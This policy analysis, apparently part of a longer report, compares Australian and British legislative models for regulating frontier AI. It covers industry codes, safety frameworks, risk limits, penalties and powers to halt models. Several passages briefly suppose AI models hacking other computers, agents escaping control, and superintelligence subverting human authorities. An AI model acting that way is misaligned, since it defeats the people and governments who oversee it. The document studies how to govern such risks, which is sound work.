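Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 has industry associations draft codes on illegal and harmful material. The eSafety Commissioner, an independent official, registers a code if its safeguards are good enough, and it then binds every company in that part of the industry. If the industry doesn't produce an acceptable code, the commissioner can write a mandatory "industry standard" instead. (This is another misleading name, since such a standard is a regulation.)

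The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, asked for the first codes in April 2022 and registered five in June 2023. She sent back the one for search engines because Google and Microsoft had just begun adding generative AI to search, and the industry had a new version ready by September. She rejected two more, one for messaging services and one for websites and file storage, and wrote standards to replace them. The standards took effect in December 2024, 32 months after her request. The process therefore took years where the industry and the regulator disagreed, although it dealt with generative AI in search within months because the industry cooperated.

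Letting industry draft a code, with the regulator able to write a standard if the code falls short, would suit testing methods for frontier AI because the developers know most about them. The European Commission never needed the similar fallback it had for its code of practice, but Julie Inman Grant, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, has used hers. An association of frontier developers, however, would consist of perhaps half a dozen companies writing rules for themselves. Australia could require evaluators and academics in the drafting group, or appoint independent experts as the EU did. The new regulator would also need staff who could write a testing standard, or the fallback would not be credible.

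Parliament has more control over the commissioner's standards than over the codes, which it never votes on. Either House can disallow a standard or a single provision of it. This is an advantage over the British procedure, because a senator could move to strike out a bad exemption and keep the rest, as long as the drafters had put the exemption in its own provision.

### Australia's critical infrastructure act

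Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which Parliament expanded in 2021 and 2022, divides the detail differently between statute and rules. The act covers energy, water, hospitals, banking and several other sectors. The statute itself sets the reporting deadlines, which are 12 hours for a cyber incident that significantly disrupts an essential service and 72 hours for lesser ones. It also requires companies to write a risk management programme, follow it and keep it up to date, but a minister decides by rules which kinds of facility this applies to and what the programme must contain.

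The general rules of February 2023 let a company choose one of several published cybersecurity frameworks, such as an ISO standard, or an equivalent. In 2025 the minister made separate, more demanding rules for telecommunications. A frontier AI act could copy this arrangement almost word for word. The company would write a safety framework, and the minister's rules would address the weak point of California's law, which is that a company can write an empty one.

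Copying the act would present two difficulties. Parliament passed the duty to have a programme in spring 2022, but it bound nobody for about ten months, until the rules came into force. The act is also designed to protect a facility from outside dangers such as hackers and floods, whereas the danger comes from the AI model itself when it breaks into somebody else's computers. Simply adding frontier AI to the list of sectors would therefore cover the theft of model weights quite well but would cover escaped agents badly.

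### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The Tony Blair Institute's paper recommended this act as a model while it was still a bill. Its most useful feature for frontier AI is how it sets a risk limit. The act requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles that aims to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads safer overall because of them. Ministers must consult businesses, road users and safety groups, and then lay the statement before Parliament, which can reject it.

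Regulations set the detailed requirements for authorising a vehicle. The company behind the vehicle is responsible for how it drives, and ministers can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The act itself makes it a crime to hide safety information from the regulator or give the regulator false information.

Parliament could write that standard because people already know roughly how dangerous human drivers are. About 1,600 people die on Britain's roads each year over some 330 billion vehicle miles, or about five deaths per billion miles. That rate includes careless drivers, so the statutory standard is stricter. Nobody has a comparable figure for the catastrophes that frontier AI might cause. Putting the act into practice has also taken time. It became law in May 2024, and a year later the government was aiming to have the whole regime working in the second half of 2027.

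### Six items, three positions

Either country would have to decide where to put six things. The table shows where each would go under the three positions. No camp has published a view on all six, so some cells are inferences from a camp's general argument.

| Item | Detail in regulations and codes | Main obligations in statute | Detail left to developers and verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Regulations, because a figure for computation goes out of date | Statute, because legislators and companies need to know whom the act covers | Statute, to confine the duties to the largest developers |
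| Incident deadline | Regulations, so that officials can adjust it after real incidents | Statute, because companies would press ministers to lengthen it | Statute, because the government has to receive the reports whoever does the testing |
| Evaluation method | Code, because methods change within months | Code, under a statutory duty to evaluate | Developer's framework or verifier's standards, so that different methods can compete |
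| Risk limit | Regulations or a code, because nobody can define it precisely yet | Statute, because it depends on values | Government sets the outcome; verifiers judge whether a developer achieves it |
| Penalty | Maximum in statute, with the method of calculation in regulations | Statute, because legislators should decide how severe punishment can be | Statute, perhaps with protection from lawsuits for certified companies |
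| Power to halt | Statute, with the procedure in regulations | Statute, including the grounds, time limit and appeal | Statute, with a verifier's warning as the usual trigger |

Advocates of statute and advocates of regulations agree that the act should contain the maximum penalty and the power to order a halt, and that the legislature should not write testing methods. They disagree about where to put the scope, deadlines and risk limit.

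On scope, Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), from a Senate inquiry, recommended defining high-risk AI by a principle and a non-exhaustive list of examples. For frontier AI, the principle could be that the act covers any general-purpose model as capable as the most advanced ones, and the list could include any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. An equally capable model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below the listed threshold but still be covered by the principle. Its developer might not know that the model is covered, so the duties should begin only after the regulator has notified the developer.

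The case for putting the incident deadline in statute is stronger in Australia and Britain than the general argument suggests, because Australia's critical infrastructure act already sets deadlines in hours and Britain's cyber bill includes one too. It would be odd to treat AI differently. Regulations would be more useful for listing the events that count as incidents. A minister could then add intrusions like the one into the Australian health portal, which California's list probably leaves out, without changing the deadline.

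The act should at least contain the evaluation duty and the right of access. Embedded evaluators with employee-like access would see trade secrets and private messages, and a company could reasonably question the regulator's authority to put them there. The evaluation methods can go in a code.

The risk limit is the hardest item. In September, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a private member's bill that would put the limit entirely in statute by banning artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence partly by a system's capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" human authorities (quoted in Mondaq, 2026). This would make clear what Parliament refuses to accept, but somebody would still have to decide when a particular model had the capability. Without government support, the bill is unlikely to pass.

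An act modelled on the Automated Vehicles Act would need a comparison to replace the careful driver. It could forbid a release that materially raises the chance of a disaster killing more than 50 people, compared with the models already available. But that baseline would change as new models were released. If ten models in a row each raised the chance by 5%, which a regulator might call immaterial, the chance would end up 63% higher than at the start. Parliament would need to fix the baseline at a set date and let ministers move it only with a vote.

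Penalties are simpler. Britain could cap them at a share of turnover, as the EU does, so the cap would grow with the company. Australia writes many fines in "penalty units", whose dollar value rises with inflation every three years, so Parliament doesn't have to amend each act. Information Age reports that the Australian government has also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" criminal offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. "Reasonable steps" is a principle, and a court would probably look to a code of practice to decide what it requires.

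Australia's critical infrastructure act offers a good template for a power to halt a model. It lets the home affairs minister order a company to act during a serious cyber incident, but only as a last resort and for at most 20 days at a time. The prime minister and the defence minister must also agree before the government's own cyber agency can step in. Members of the House of Lords have proposed a similar last-resort power to shut down data centres or AI systems in Britain. The government rejected it and told the BBC that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq. That is true of a model running on American servers, but it is a weak argument against a power to close a data centre in Britain or to order a company to stop serving British customers.

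### Ways to combine statute and delegation

Legislatures have several devices for delegating detail without giving up control of it, and they can use different ones for different items.

The statutory minimum, which rules made under the statute could raise but not reduce, should cover both the reporting deadline and the list of reportable events. Otherwise, a minister who couldn't lengthen the deadline could get much the same effect by deleting half the events.

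Criteria for updating specify when and why officials should change a rule. Meakin-Durrant (2026), in *Westminster 'must get better at governing for a world with AI'*, reported that Darren Jones, then a senior minister, defended taking the online safety powers before consulting on how to use them, because ministers could then act without waiting years for another bill. Criteria are a partial remedy for such powers, and they can also force action. For example, an act could require the regulator to reconsider the compute threshold within 60 days whenever a model below it matched a covered model in an official test, and to publish its decision.

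Requirements for legislative approval can be more or less strict. Besides the affirmative and negative procedures, a British act can allow urgent regulations to start at once and lapse unless both Houses approve them within a fixed period, often 28 or 40 days. This procedure would suit a new danger like the escaped agents of 2026. In Australia, the power of either House to disallow regulations matters more when the government does not control the Senate. Neither country needs a vote each time the regulator changes a testing method, and a small regulator could not cope with that requirement.

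Expiry dates work better for powers and restrictions than for ordinary duties. When an emergency order lapses, the government has to justify renewing it, but developers can stop reporting incidents if that duty lapses because Parliament was busy. Most Australian regulations already expire after about ten years, but today's frontier models did not exist ten years ago. Two years would be more sensible for a rule based on a particular test.

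A compulsory review keeps the rule in force while somebody checks it. British law already requires ministers to put a review clause in many regulations that affect business, normally with a first review within five years. Frontier AI needs reviews sooner, within about one year for the compute threshold and two for the code. The reviewer should also have to make a decision, unlike California's officials, who only give advice.

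Interim rules fill the gap between the act and the first regulations. Australia's bill could include a schedule with a simple version of each duty: report within 72 hours, give evaluators access, and test with state-of-the-art methods. The schedule would apply from a fixed date, and each duty in it would lapse when the regulator finished its own rules on that duty.

A British government still worried about losing access to American models could put the duties in statute and let ministers decide when they take effect. That would give ministers a credible threat against companies that stopped cooperating with voluntary tests. But ministers might never bring the duties into force. In 1928 Parliament passed an act to fix the date of Easter and left the start date to the government, and the act has still not come into force. A safer version would start the duties automatically after two years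 unless both Houses voted for a delay.
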